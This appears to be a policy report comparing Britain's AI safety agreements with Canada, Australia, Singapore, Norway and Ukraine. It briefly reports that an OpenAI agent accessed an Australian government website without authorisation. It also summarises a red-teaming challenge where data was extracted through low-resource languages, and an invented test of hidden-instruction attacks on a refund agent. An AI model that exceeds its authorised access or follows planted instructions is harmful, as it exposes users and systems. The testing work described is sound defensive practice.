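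The NCSC publishes figures for services that organisations sign up for. Certifications under Cyber Essentials, its scheme for basic protections, rose by almost 20 per cent in a year, and enrolment in its Early Warning service rose by 52 per cent, according to techUK. Neither figure measures use of the joint AI guidance. A smaller signatory that wanted evidence of use could require the guidelines in government contracts for AI systems and count how many suppliers meet them.

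## Canada and Australia: agreements between institutes

Canada and Australia can exchange secret reports with Britain through the Five Eyes. Their AI safety institutes are much newer than their cyber agencies, and the governments arranged cooperation between the institutes in separate agreements. Canada agreed a partnership with Britain in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026. Australia signed an MoU with Britain on 25 May 2026. Both countries already worked with UK AISI in the Network's joint tests, so a bilateral agreement is useful only if it adds to that work.

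### Britain and Canada in 2024

The two governments announced their partnership on 20 May 2024, before Canada had an institute. Canada created one that November, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing that helps the minister answer questions in Parliament.

In the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), the two governments still made some fairly specific promises. They would "put measures in place" for secondments, in which one institute lends staff to the other, and would share computing resources. For joint projects, UK AISI would share with the Canadian institute its priority access to the AI Research Resource, Britain's public computing facilities for AI research. The two ministries had already published an MoU on computing in January, the UK government's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute*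 (2024).

The two institutes also intended to work with their American counterpart on "systemic AI safety", which means protecting the social systems in which people use AI. The governments promised to exchange information regularly on safety standards, and expected their institutes to support future editions of the international scientific report on AI risks. They postponed the details until Canada had announced more about its institute, and said they would work towards a memorandum of understanding.

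### What the first partnership delivered

The clearest result of the Canadian partnership is Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project, which the Government of Canada announced in July 2025 as a partnership with Britain. The Canadian institute also hosted the Network's third in-person meeting in Vancouver and took part in the joint tests. But Australia took part in the tests too, without an agreement between its institute and UK AISI, so Canada's participation in them is weak evidence of the partnership's effect.

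There is less evidence for the other promises. The briefing from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada counts 13 government projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection and the risks of autonomous agents. It mentions foreign partners in general terms, but no secondment to or from UK AISI and no use of British computing power. Officials write such briefings to help a minister defend an institute, so they would probably have mentioned a secondment or the use of British computing power if there had been one. However, the briefing dates from September 2025, with additions up to November, so it would not cover an exchange in the following year.

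Britain and Canada probably never signed the promised MoU. The Canadian institute's website, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, links to an MoU with Australia but not to one with Britain. Canada also signed an MoU with South Korea in July 2026. In December 2025 the British and Canadian governments said their institutes would "continue to collaborate" but named no project (Government of Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure*, 2025).

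### The renewal of October 2026

The British and Canadian governments published the same text on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office published it in Britain, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published it in Canada as *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The two governments set priorities in three areas.

They will work on interoperable standards for AI security and look for subjects on which to seek common international standards. Standards are interoperable if one country can recognise work done under the other's. A Canadian company that had documented its security measures for a British customer would then not have to redo that work in Canada.

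They will share more information and use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". They will also exchange lessons on resilience, meaning how well society and the economy can cope with an attack or a failure.

The institutes will regularly share information about the capabilities of frontier models, new risks and evaluation methods. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They did not define a coordinated evaluation, but they could, for example, divide a large set of tests between them, or both run the same test to check each other's results.

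The announcement refers to "deepening" the partnership, and the renewal does add a Five Eyes clause and regular exchanges on capabilities. But the governments weakened their commitment on staff. In 2024 they said they would put measures in place for secondments, and in 2026 they promised only to explore exchanges. The renewal no longer mentions shared computing power, the planned MoU or research with the American institute.

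The governments renewed the partnership less than three weeks after Politico reported that the White House wanted to restrict British access to new models. But the text has no provision for Britain losing access again.

### Australia's two memoranda with Britain

Britain and Australia had already signed an MoU, *UK-Australia cooperation in online safety and security* (UK government, 2024), on 20 February 2024. It covers online safety issues including child abuse material, scams, disinformation and age checks. AI comes up mainly as something that affects these issues. The two governments agreed to hold an annual policy dialogue to review progress and set priorities. Either can leave the agreement with six months' notice.

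The MoU of 25 May 2026 is only loosely connected to the 2024 online safety MoU, although ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* presented it as building on that agreement. Australia's communications minister signed the 2024 MoU, and its assistant minister for science and technology signed the 2026 one. Neither government mentioned the earlier MoU when it announced the new one.

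The governments have apparently not published the full text of the 2026 MoU. The overview from the Australian Government lists three aims:

- sharing information and expertise on AI capabilities, risks and testing;
- joint research, including ways to measure and manage risks;
- support for the work of the Network.

The UK government also announced that the MoU would "open the door to staff exchanges" and that the institutes would track how AI could help both cyber attackers and defenders. The Australian overview and the ministers' press release, the Australian Government's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*, do not mention staff exchanges. ITPro went further than either government and wrote that the deal provided for staff exchanges.

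A third MoU is between Australia and Canada, and both governments have made its full text public. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), published on 5 March, gave each side 30 days to name the officials in charge. Together they had 180 days to write a workplan, so it was due by the start of September at the latest. Each pays its own costs, and neither has to spend anything extra. They do not have to publish the workplan, so outsiders can't check whether they met the deadline.

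### The commitments side by side

In the table, "firm" means the governments said they would do something, "aim" means they said they intended to, and "explore" means they said they would only consider it. None of the commitments is legally binding. The entries for the British-Australian MoU of 2026 are based on the Australian overview and the British press release, so the full text may contain more.

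| Agreement | Commitment | Strength | Budget, deadline or reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Canada, May 2024 | Measures for secondments | Firm | None |
| | Shared access to British computing resources | Firm | None; no amount of computing time |
| | Regular exchange on safety standards | Firm | None; no interval |
| | Research on systemic AI safety with the American institute | Aim | None |
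| | A later MoU | Aim | None |
| UK–Canada, October 2026 | Work on interoperable standards | Firm | None |
| | More information-sharing, including through Five Eyes channels | Firm | None |
| | Exchange of lessons on resilience | Firm | None |
| | Regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and methods | Firm | None; no interval |
| | Staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations | Explore | None |
| UK–Australia, May 2026 | Sharing of information and expertise | Aim | None published |
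| | Joint research | Aim | None published |
| | Support for the Network | Aim | None published |
| | Staff exchanges | Explore | None published |
| UK–Australia online safety, February 2024 | Policy dialogue | Firm | Yearly review of progress |
| Australia–Canada, March 2026 | Named contact officials | Firm | 30 days |
| | Joint workplan | Firm | 180 days; no funding |

The governments made their firmest commitments to talking to each other, which takes few resources. In 2026 they did not commit to staff exchanges or joint evaluations, which would take specialists away from other work. A lack of resources does not explain why the British texts have no deadlines, because the Australia–Canada MoU has them and involves two institutes with less capacity than the British one.

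### What a new institute can take from an older one

Software is the easiest thing to adopt from another institute, and institutes need no MoU to use tools that are free to everyone. Inspect, UK AISI's free evaluation platform, runs the tasks, records what the model does and scores the result, so a new team does not have to build these functions itself. In July 2026 UK AISI presented another aid, its newly released Engineering Playbook, to the Network in Seoul.

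Procedures are harder to copy. The Network's guidance explains how to run a published benchmark, but a new institute also has to decide who may see a dangerous result, how to store an unreleased model's answers and when to warn a minister. UK AISI has already had to settle such questions, and its internal rules would save a newcomer a lot of trial and error. It may not want to publish all of them, because an attacker could learn from them how it protects its material, but it could share them privately under a bilateral agreement.

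Some knowledge is best learned from people. When a model scores badly, for example, it takes experience to suspect that the test is faulty rather than that the model is weak. An Australian tester could learn this judgement by spending six months with a British team. But a small institute will find it hard to spare one of its few testers for so long. The visitor would also need a security clearance, and might still not see unreleased models if the developer's terms limited access to UK AISI's own staff.

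### The Australian institute's first year

The Australian government announced its institute on 25 November 2025. *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, describes the plan for setting it up. Some staff already followed AI risks and worked with foreign partners. Other work had to wait for recruitment and computer systems, which officials expected to take several months, with a slowdown over the summer holidays. They planned to be able to test frontier models in-house by 30 April 2026.

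The institute is a branch of the department, with A$29.8 million over four years. It has no statutory powers and does not enforce any rules. Officials planned four teams:

- Emerging AI Risks, which follows new developments and reports of harm;
- Technical AI Safety Evaluation, which tests models and does research;
- AI Risk Advisory, which advises agencies and regulators and deals with outside experts and the intelligence community;
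- AI Regulatory Engagement, which handles requests from the public sector and tracks whether regulators act on risks.

Only one of the Australian institute's four teams tests models, so UK AISI can help most directly with a fairly small part of the institute's work. The other three teams mostly need to know Australian law and the agencies that apply it.

Officials may have missed the April target. When ministers signed the MoU with Britain on 25 May, the Australian Government still described its AI Safety Institute as "currently being established". But in June the institute reported on its website that it had in-house technical specialists and worked with the Australian Signals Directorate (the signals intelligence agency) and CSIRO (the national science agency). It did not list any model that it had tested alone.

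More details followed in July at a forum in Sydney, where Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister, called the institute "a national testing capability". Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, reported that its head was Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist. The institute was working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, to study the risks of several AI agents acting together, and with CSIRO on alignment. Conroy planned to address both present harms to Australians, especially vulnerable people, and the dangers of frontier models. Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, doubted that the institute had enough money for all this.

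Besides relying on Britain, the institute cooperates with frontier developers under memoranda of understanding. Australia has one with Anthropic, according to LabOnline's *Australia signs AI collaboration agreement with Anthropic*. A direct channel to a developer is useful when UK AISI lacks access or may not pass on what it knows, but it would not have helped against the American export order of June 2026.

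In the same month, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian authorities until September, according to Arab48, an Arabic news site that drew on an Associated Press report. Institutes that cooperate still can't warn each other about an incident if the developer has told neither of them.

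The Australian government turned to legislation. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator that could impose "significant penalties", according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*. Companies would have to notify the government of security incidents and allow independent evaluation of their models. The institute would provide the regulator with technical expertise, according to Arab48.

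If Parliament passes such a law, Australia will have a legal basis for evaluations, which Britain lacks. The Australian institute could then share its own results with the British one. But the government was still writing the legislation in November, and it is not clear whether companies would have to allow tests before release or only once Australians can use a model. A developer might also choose not to offer its strongest model in Australia because the market is small.

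### What evaluators should share

Institutes that agree to exchange information still have to decide what to share. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, recommends selective disclosure, in which evaluators are as open as possible by default and hold back only details that could help someone do harm or spoil the test.

Testers should always explain why they ran the evaluation and what use of the model it represents. They should report the method, the exact version of the model and its settings, any ties to the developer, and how uncertain the result is. The Canadian institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. If testers repeated the test with similar questions, the score could plausibly lie anywhere between 74 and 89 per cent. A rival model that answers 87 correctly is not clearly better,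 because the margin of error on the difference between the two is about ten points and the observed difference is four.

Evaluators should withhold test sets on weapons or cyber attacks, because these may contain correct answers that would help an attacker. They should also withhold successful methods for getting round a model's safeguards, which anyone could follow as instructions. Even harmless questions should be withheld, because they lose their value if developers train models on them.

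Keeping some questions secret also helps evaluators detect such training. If a model scores 90 per cent on the published half of a test and 70 per cent on an equally difficult secret half, it has probably seen the published questions before. The Canadian institute thinks evaluators need to withhold a large share of the questions, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material. It does not specify the exact share.

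How much detail evaluators disclose depends on who receives it. Suppose UK AISI found a prompt that made a model explain how to produce a nerve agent. The public could learn which model failed, how often, and roughly what kind of method the testers used. The Canadian institute could receive the prompt over a secure connection and try it on other models. The developer would need the prompt and the model's full answers to repair the safeguard. Evaluators can also publish how they built and checked a weapons test set, perhaps with invented examples, so that others can judge its quality without seeing the real questions.

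The Canadian institute counts the members of the Network among the bodies that could receive methods for bypassing safeguards. But its MoU with Australia does not authorise the two countries to share classified information. They could share an unclassified prompt in confidence, but Canada would need another arrangement to obtain a set of weapons questions that the Australian government had classified.

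### Restating old contacts or authorising new ones

Much of the evidence suggests that these agreements mostly restate existing contacts. The 2024 promise on computing followed an MoU on the same subject, and the Five Eyes had channels for secret reports decades before anyone mentioned AI in them. Australia is an even better example because it took part in the joint tests and joined the Alignment Project before it signed its MoU with Britain. The best-documented forms of cooperation between Canada and Britain were therefore possible without a bilateral agreement.

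The usual argument for a signed agreement is that it gives officials authority to share information. A tester has good reasons to withhold an unpublished result, because it may be wrong, it may embarrass a developer, and a partner may leak it. Thurnherr (2025) argued in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the Network, withhold others and decide on the rest case by case. To make those case-by-case decisions, an official needs to know that ministers approve of sharing in principle and that the recipient will protect the material.

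The Australia–Canada MoU allows the institutes to exchange information, and expects the recipient to keep it confidential and give reasonable notice before passing it on. This helps them share draft methods, test logs and early results, which are neither public nor classified. But all sharing is subject to each country's laws, and the MoU excludes classified material.

The British-Canadian renewal addresses that gap by naming the Five Eyes channels. The clause could matter in practice because the Canadian institute belongs to an industry ministry, not an intelligence service, and would not routinely receive such reports. The clause does not show that the institute now receives them. Australia's institute may be able to receive similar material through the Australian Signals Directorate without such a clause.

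The public record on Canada better supports the sceptic. In two years, the partnership produced no publicly visible secondments, shared computing power or promised MoU, and the governments then weakened their promise on staff. It is too early to judge Australia's MoU, which was a few months old when the government announced its regulator. Confidential exchanges may have increased in both cases, but nobody outside the governments can know. The institutes could settle part of the question without revealing anything sensitive by reporting each year how many people they seconded and which evaluations they coordinated.

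## Singapore: a small state that leads on testing methods

Singapore is outside the Five Eyes and has no frontier developer, but it helped lead all three of the Network's joint tests. Its government wants businesses to adopt AI and expects them to do so only if they trust it. In The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, compared AI with civil aviation, saying that neither passengers nor crew would board a plane without safety standards. Singapore also wants a global reputation as a testbed for AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*.

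### A university centre and a government agency

Singapore made an existing centre its AI safety institute, whereas Australia built its institute from scratch. On 22 May 2024, the day after the Seoul summit statement, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital economy, gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

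IMDA sets policy and deals with foreign governments, while the centre leads the technical work, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*. The centre has a S$50 million grant that began in October 2022, before the institute existed. The grant also covers research on other "trust technologies", work with companies and the training of 100 researchers, so the institute's own budget must be smaller. The institute has apparently not published how many staff it has.

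The institute tests models and agents and also studies effects on society, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Its main software is Moonshot, the open-source toolkit used for the Network's language tests. IMDA also publishes guides for companies. The voluntary guidelines in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) draw on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real products. A second kit, for AI agents, followed in October 2026.

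Singapore plans for private firms to do much of the testing. In May 2026 Teo announced a scheme to accredit them, which would be the first in Asia according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). A small public institute can then concentrate on methods while the accredited firms test most products.

### The memorandum with the United Kingdom

Teo and Peter Kyle, then British Technology Secretary, signed the Memorandum of Cooperation in London on 6 November 2024. The governments seem to have published only a summary. According to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, the memorandum covers four areas:

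- joint research on AI safety;
- international standards and protocols;
- exchange of knowledge between the two institutes;
- joint development of ways to test AI throughout its life cycle.

The memorandum also covers information sharing and intellectual property rights. Two institutes that write a test set together need to settle who may publish or reuse it.

Ian Hogarth, chair of the British institute, called the memorandum "the first step in a long-term ambition", GovConExec reported. Most of the later cooperation on public record took place through the Network. The two institutes were already testing Llama-3.1 with the Americans when the ministers signed, and each led part of the two exercises in 2025. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists bilateral work with Japan, Canada and South Korea, but none with Britain. The public record would look much the same without the memorandum, though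 it may have made joint leadership easier or led to confidential exchanges.

Singapore had several partners, including Britain. It agreed a similar arrangement with the European Union two weeks later, according to MDDI's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024).

### Languages that other testers cover poorly

Singapore has four official languages and its neighbours speak many more, so its testers have good reason to test AI models in languages other than English. Its AI safety institute worked with Japan to translate local safety benchmarks, and with Canada to check whether judge models grade consistently across languages.

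In 2026 Singapore also invited people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries to try to extract confidential data from AI applications, in English and regional languages. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a web page that also presents the institute's other reports, reports that security was inconsistent and protection was inadequate across languages.

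One participant took 1.09 hours to extract data from an application in English but got it immediately in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, according to IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026). This is a single case, and if the participant tried English first, the practice would have helped in Khmer. Still, a Cambodian bank that relied on an English test when buying such an application could be badly misled. Some applications also protected their data on one attempt and leaked it on another, given the same prompt. IMDA suggests that random variation in a model's wording can get past filters that look for particular words.

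### Testing an application instead of a model

An AI system, or application, is a whole product built around a model. It may also include a company's documents, filters on inputs and outputs, and tools for taking action. A model with excellent benchmark scores can still fail once a company connects it to its own data and customers. The Network left open how to test whole systems, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute published its answer in July 2026 in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*

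The institute mentions a customer-service chatbot that makes up a refund policy. The example below applies the institute's steps to a similar case. The ferry company and all the numbers are invented.

The company wants an AI agent to answer questions about refunds, look up bookings and refund up to S$300. Its testers first ask what the agent can do, which safeguards it has and what happens if they fail. The agent might invent a rule, pay the wrong person, or claim to have paid when it has not. It might also reveal another passenger's details or follow an instruction hidden in an e-mail. Tests of school mathematics or graduate-level science would not detect any of these failures.

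Next, the testers build a realistic environment. They use the agent through the same interface as passengers, with the same filters, tools and memory of earlier conversations, but connect it to a dummy payment service so that no money moves.

They then write the test cases by listing the kinds of request and picking some of each, so that the test covers rare but costly requests as well as common ones. Some messages are angry, some lack a booking number, and some come from fraudsters. They try a small batch first to check that the test itself works.

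Only now do they choose metrics, one or more for each risk.

| Risk | Metric | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Invented refund rule | Share of answers that agree with the company's rules | Judge model, with human checks |
| Wrong payment | Share of cases with the right amount and recipient | Automatic check of the payment record |
| False claim of payment | Share of claims that match the payment record | Judge model and payment record |
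| Leak of personal data | Share of conversations with a leak | Automatic search, with human checks |
| Hidden instruction | Share of attacks that succeed | Automatic check of the agent's actions |

For some tasks, the testers also have to measure how the agent reached its result. The company requires an identity check before any payment, so the testers confirm that the agent did the two in that order. For a question about timetables, they check only the final result, because the agent could find the answer in several ways and requiring a fixed order would penalise good answers.

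Finally, they set the pass marks. For ordinary errors, the company can compare the agent with its staff. If the agent handles 188 of 200 requests correctly, or 94 per cent, and the staff manage 95 per cent, the agent may be good enough. But suppose 30 of those requests contained a hidden instruction, and in one of them the agent paid the attacker. If the company has decided that this must never happen, it has to fix the fault and test again, whatever the agent's overall score.

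Even with 30 clean results in the second test, the true failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent.

IMDA worked with Singapore Airlines and the testing firm Resaro to test a real product of this general kind, a search assistant, according to Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*.

Specialising in testing applications suits a country without privileged access to models. The ferry company can let testers in without asking the model's developer, and the test covers what its passengers will use. But it gives little evidence of whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. Companies in Singapore's pilot worried most about inaccurate, incomplete or unreliable output, followed by breaches of existing rules, according to *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* by the AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary that works with industry. The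 Singapore AI Safety Institute acknowledges that results are also hard to compare between applications. A company also has to test again when the developer changes the model.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore also brings together researchers who seldom work on a common text. In April 2025 it held its first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. The resulting report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), divides technical research into three areas:

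- Risk assessment: researchers find out how severe and how likely a harm is, so that developers can decide what to build and release.
- Development: they work out how to specify the behaviour they want, design a system to match and verify that it does.
- Control: they look for ways to monitor a system after release and to intervene when it goes wrong.

The idea is defence in depth, in which each layer may catch what the one before it missed.

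*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which followed a second meeting in May 2026, added societal resilience as a fourth area. The 2025 report had treated it as part of control. It became a separate area because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

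More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. They include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and from UK AISI and the EU's AI Office. The list of contributors includes nobody from CAISI, the American government's institute.

Such a varied group could agree partly because the text covers what to study and leaves out policy. Bengio and colleagues argue that rivals lose little by sharing research on managing risks, at least when it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. But a company gives up almost nothing by agreeing that a problem deserves research, and no contributor had to promise money. Bengio and colleagues also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so developers need stronger reasons to use those methods, and a research agenda can't provide those reasons.

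### The AI Playbook for Small States

The AI Playbook for Small States covers governments that are still working out how to use AI. Singapore and Rwanda presented it at the United Nations on 22 September 2024. According to Human Resources Online, IMDA developed it with Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation after consulting members of the Digital Forum of Small States from the start of that year. Singapore convenes the forum.

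Small states have particular trouble with money, small home markets, data and skilled people, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's summary, *Introduction of AI Playbook for Small States*. Rwanda and Singapore had promised advice on designing, developing, evaluating and using AI securely within such limits, The New Times reported in *Rwanda, Singapore to lead development of AI governance playbook for small states*.

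Most of the playbook's advice comes through examples. It collects members' accounts of how they put their AI strategies and policies into practice, and covers governance, safety and effects on society, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore and Rwanda launch world's first AI playbook for small states*. A ministry with few staff can learn from what a country of similar size has managed to do. But governments tend to describe their own policies favourably, and a practice that works in Singapore may depend on skills and money that most members lack.

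### Ties with Washington, Beijing and London

Singapore works differently with Britain, China and the United States. It has a formal agreement with Britain. Its visible contact with China is among experts. Professors from Tsinghua University sit on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, helps to run its secretariat. Singapore has tested models alongside the American institute, but its newest ties to the United States are with companies.

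IMDA signed a memorandum on AI safety and security with Microsoft on 12 June 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). Anthropic followed on 14 October with a memorandum that provides for technical exchanges on evaluating its models. Anthropic's head of policy for the region confirmed that Singapore still gets no priority access to the company's unreleased models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*).

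The government is also an investor in Anthropic and a customer. GIC, its sovereign wealth fund, led Anthropic's US$30 billion funding round in February 2026, and more than 1,500 officers of the government's technology agency use the company's coding tool. These ties give the government reasons to want Anthropic to succeed, which is awkward when its institute has to look for faults in the company's models.

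Teo has explained why Singapore does not require developers to give access. In CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, she said that access alone does not give a complete picture of the risks, and that a rigid requirement could make companies share less. Her first point is true, but testers still learn more with access than without it. Her second is more persuasive, because a developer can refuse a country of six million people and lose little. Australia's market is also fairly small, but it has chosen to legislate.

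Singapore's contacts with all three powers probably limit what it can receive and pass on. It can't use the Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. Before sharing an unpublished method for bypassing a model's safeguards, a British official would also have to consider that Singapore's institute is in a university and that Singapore works with Chinese laboratories. Singapore has to be careful too, because an American developer would stop confiding in it if its findings reached a Chinese competitor. Singapore may receive secret material through defence or intelligence contacts, which governments do not disclose. Its open work is largely material that all three powers can safely read, such as testing methods, translated questions and research priorities.

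Singapore has been trying to get frontier AI companies to share more information about incidents. In October 2026 K. Shanmugam, the minister for national security, said that Singapore and several other countries had approached these companies about transparency and future threats, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). The next day Anthropic told reporters that it would share information about cyber incidents as quickly as it responsibly could, which leaves the timing to the company.

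On 28 October Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed a voluntary pilot for reporting AI incidents, modelled on aviation, where airlines report near misses as well as accidents. Countries would first agree on incident categories and then work out how to exchange details securely, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. The pilot could give countries outside the Five Eyes their own channel, if participants trust one another enough to use it.

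### What poorer small states can copy

Singapore started with a well-funded research centre, an experienced digital agency and dozens of companies ready to have their products tested. Few small states have any of these. Hosting a conference that attracts both OpenAI and Huawei also takes money and good relations with both the United States and China, and one such conference may be enough.

Other countries can use Singapore's results more easily than they can reproduce them. Any government can download Moonshot and follow the starter kits without signing an agreement. It can also contribute speakers of its languages, as Kenya did in the Network's tests, and learn how to test by taking part. Rwanda is much poorer than Singapore but co-led the playbook, for which practical experience of government mattered more than computing power.

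Testing applications is harder to copy in countries where few local companies build them. If people mostly use foreign chatbots on their phones, no domestic company can give testers access, and the government can test the product only as an ordinary customer. A government has more influence over the applications it buys. A ministry that orders a chatbot for benefit claims could make a test in the national language a condition of the contract. The Singapore AI Safety Institute advises evaluators with few resources to start with a small, focused sample. Most governments could manage a few dozen realistic questions, graded by the staff who handle such claims.

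## Norway and Ukraine: exchanging energy, computing power and data for expertise

Canada, Australia and Singapore mostly offer Britain more testers, researchers and methods, which it already has. Norway has plenty of clean electricity for data centres, and Ukraine has millions of labelled images from a war, both of which Britain lacks. Norway and Ukraine both signed AI agreements with Britain in the second half of 2026, but only one part of the Norwegian agreement concerns testing advanced models, and the Ukrainian agreement is about military systems.

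### The Norwegian statement of November 2026

Narayan and Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's Minister of Digitalisation and Public Governance, signed their statement in Oslo on 12 November. In the Cabinet Office text, they committed only to "explore collaboration" in six "potential areas".

- Computing: companies could host "national compute assets and public workloads", meaning state-owned AI computers and the computing jobs of public bodies. The two countries will also look for chances to try out and sell new chips from either of them.
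- Defence: Taskforce RAID, a British military unit for AI, and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI will look for systems to develop, test and use together.
- AI security: UK AISI and AI Norway will share good practice on testing and knowledge of what advanced models can do. The NCSC and its Norwegian counterpart, NSM, will handle the cyber security side.
- Governance: the governments will try to make international rules on AI more compatible, two months after Norway and Finland launched their call for control of frontier models.
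- Research policy: they will compare ways of funding research and supporting new companies.
- Other technologies: they will discuss how AI combines with quantum technology, biotechnology and robotics.

The defence part has the firmest basis. According to RUSI, Britain and Norway signed the Lunna House Agreement in December 2025, committing them to a joint fleet of anti-submarine frigates and closer work on uncrewed systems. The joint fleet gives both navies a practical reason to share the software on board.

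Norway has several partners, including Britain. In March 2026 Karianne Tung, then the digitalisation minister, signed a similar statement with Canada. She wanted "robust options" in AI and large language models, according to the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Norway collaborating with Canada on digital sovereignty and AI* (2026). In the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), the ministers also agreed to "remain in regular contact", and the British text contains a nearly identical sentence. Such phrases are standard in diplomacy and are little guide to how much work will follow.

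### AI Norway compared with a safety institute

AI Norway (KI Norge) helps organisations use AI. A Norwegian Government speech to companies, *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI*, called a lack of competence the biggest barrier to AI, ahead of technology and regulation. AI Norway is meant to lower that barrier with practical guidance and a regulatory sandbox, where a company can try out a new product under supervision and learn how the law applies to it. This work does not include searching frontier models for dangerous abilities, which is UK AISI's main job. Norway is also not a member of the Network.

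Norway has some of what a testing body needs. Its supercomputer, Olivia, has 17 times the computing capacity Norway had before. The government also funds six AI research centres, one of which works on trust, and a national language model is on its way. A Norwegian team could use Inspect to test open-weight models on Olivia, but Norway would still need a permanent group of experienced testers.

At first, knowledge would therefore flow mostly from Britain to Norway. AI Norway could turn British findings into advice for Norwegian hospitals and local councils choosing a model. In return, Norwegians could write and grade tests in Norwegian and the Sami languages, which the Network's joint tests did not cover. That would be useful, but Norway could contribute much more in computing.

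### The value of power and secure hosting

Britain needs much more computing power, and has committed £2 billion to expanding its capacity twentyfold by 2030, according to the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Electricity is one of the obstacles, because data centres cannot run their chips until they have power. *UK Budget 2026* (Chapman, 2026) reports that the October 2026 Budget gave critical data centres priority access to the electrical grid, which implies that connections are scarce.

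Norway generates most of its electricity from hydropower, and its cold climate makes data centres easier to cool. Power is cheapest in the north, while prices in the south often follow those of the European countries it is connected to by cable. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, so a price £10 lower per megawatt-hour would save it about £8.8 million a year.

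Distance matters little for many computing jobs. Training a model can take weeks, and a large evaluation repeats its tasks thousands of times, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second across the North Sea makes no difference. Trust in the host country matters more, because the host controls the site and its power supply, and its courts can order a search. Britain would want to place state computers only in a country with reliable courts and a shared interest in defence, which rules out many places with cheap electricity.

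Hosting abroad also creates a new weak point, the seabed cables that would carry the connection. The two prime ministers discussed Russian "hybrid aggression" at sea when they met in September, according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with Prime Minister Støre of Norway* (2026). Norwegian computing power also would not solve UK AISI's problem with access to American models, and a developer might not let the institute run an unreleased model in Norway.

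### The Ukrainian declaration of August 2026

President Volodymyr Zelensky and Burnham signed the declaration in Kyiv on 24 August. The UK government text divides the partnership into three pillars:

1. Governments develop models together, set up secure ways to share data and computing power, and carry out joint assurance, which means showing that a system is reliable enough to use.
2. Companies develop, test and deploy systems for military problems that the two governments have agreed on.
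3. Universities study autonomy, assurance, cyber security and synthetic data (artificial data that imitates the real thing).

The leaders wanted to begin with pilot projects and promised further arrangements "within the next few months". If both sides agree, they can extend the results to trusted allies.

British access to Avengers AI Labs attracted the most attention, but the two governments announced it separately and the declaration does not mention it. Avengers is a platform on which Ukraine's defence ministry lets companies train AI for drones. It holds about 5 million frames of battlefield footage, mostly from DELTA, the Ukrainian army's combat management system, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Each frame is labelled with what it shows, such as a tank, an artillery piece or a Shahed attack drone. Companies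 train a model to recognise targets by comparing its predictions with these labels.

The ministry claims that a system trained on this data detects 70 per cent of enemy targets in live video. Judging the system's accuracy also requires its rate of false alarms. Suppose a video shows 100 enemy vehicles and 900 harmless objects. If the system detects 70 of the vehicles but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless objects, 45 of its 115 alarms, or 39 per cent, would be false.

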